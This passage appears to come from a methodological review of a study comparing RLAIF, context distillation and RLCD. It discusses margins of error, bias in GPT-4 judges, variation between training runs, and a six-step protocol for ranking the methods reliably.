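The order of RLAIF and context distillation is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain results. With 7B data, GPT-4's harmlessness results for the two methods against RLCD differ by 15.1 points, with a margin of about 3.6. With 30B data they differ by 4.2 points, with a margin of about 4.2. The human scores with 30B data differ by only 0.09, with a margin of about 0.39. People and GPT-4 clearly put context distillation ahead with 7B data, but the reversal with 30B data could be chance. These margins treat the two comparisons as independent, and could be somewhat smaller in an analysis that accounts for their shared prompts.

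Halving a margin of error takes four times as many comparisons. When two policies are nearly even, about 400 comparisons give a margin of 5 points, 1,100 give 3 points and 9,600 give 1 point. When a paper reports many results, some will also look significant by chance. There are 24 main GPT-4 results, and if every pair of policies were equally good, about one of the 24 would still differ from an even split by more than its 95% margin.

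A large sample from a biased judge can give a precise but wrong ranking, because more comparisons don't remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues estimate average self-preference at between 1.18 and 1.26 places, a very narrow range.

### Variation between training runs

These intervals show how much a result would vary with other prompts, but not how much it would vary if the policies were trained again. Retraining with the same method gives a different policy because the sampled answers, the order of the data and the preference model's initialization are partly random. Yang and colleagues report one result for each comparison, so readers can't tell from their tables whether a method is better or just had a lucky training run.

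The two sources of variation add up:

standard error = √(sampling variance + variance between runs)

*Curriculum-RLAIF* reports variation of 1 to 4 points across five runs. If win rates in Yang and colleagues' experiment varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error on GPT-4's 69.7% would grow from 2.8 points to about 6.5. RLCD would still be ahead of context distillation, but its 60.3% win rate against RLAIF with 30B data would be much less secure evidence of a win, and a 5-point lead would be weak evidence of any real difference.

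Adding test prompts can't reduce the variation between training runs. In this example, the margin would still be 5.9 points with unlimited prompts, but training each method five times and testing every run on the same 1,000 prompts would lower it to about 3.9. Once a test has 1,000 comparisons, additional training runs will therefore probably reduce the margin more than additional judgments, although they cost more.

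### A protocol for a trustworthy ranking

A new comparison of the three methods could avoid most of these problems with six steps:

1. Compare every pair of methods directly, including RLAIF with context distillation, on prompts that played no part in training or tuning.
2. Use judges from at least two model families, neither of them related to the teacher, labeler or policy. Have people rate a random sample of the same pairs and report κ as well as raw agreement.
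3. Show every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. *DIAL* (2026) goes further by estimating each judge's position bias and then using a limited number of human comparisons to bring the corrected verdicts closer to people's preferences.
4. Report average answer lengths, with win rates both before and after length correction. If the winner changes, have people check whether the extra text is useful and accurate.
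5. Train each method several times, ideally at least five, and calculate margins that cover both prompts and training runs.
6. Decide before testing which measure counts most and how large a difference would matter in practice. If the interval includes both a useful gain and a loss, report the order as unresolved.
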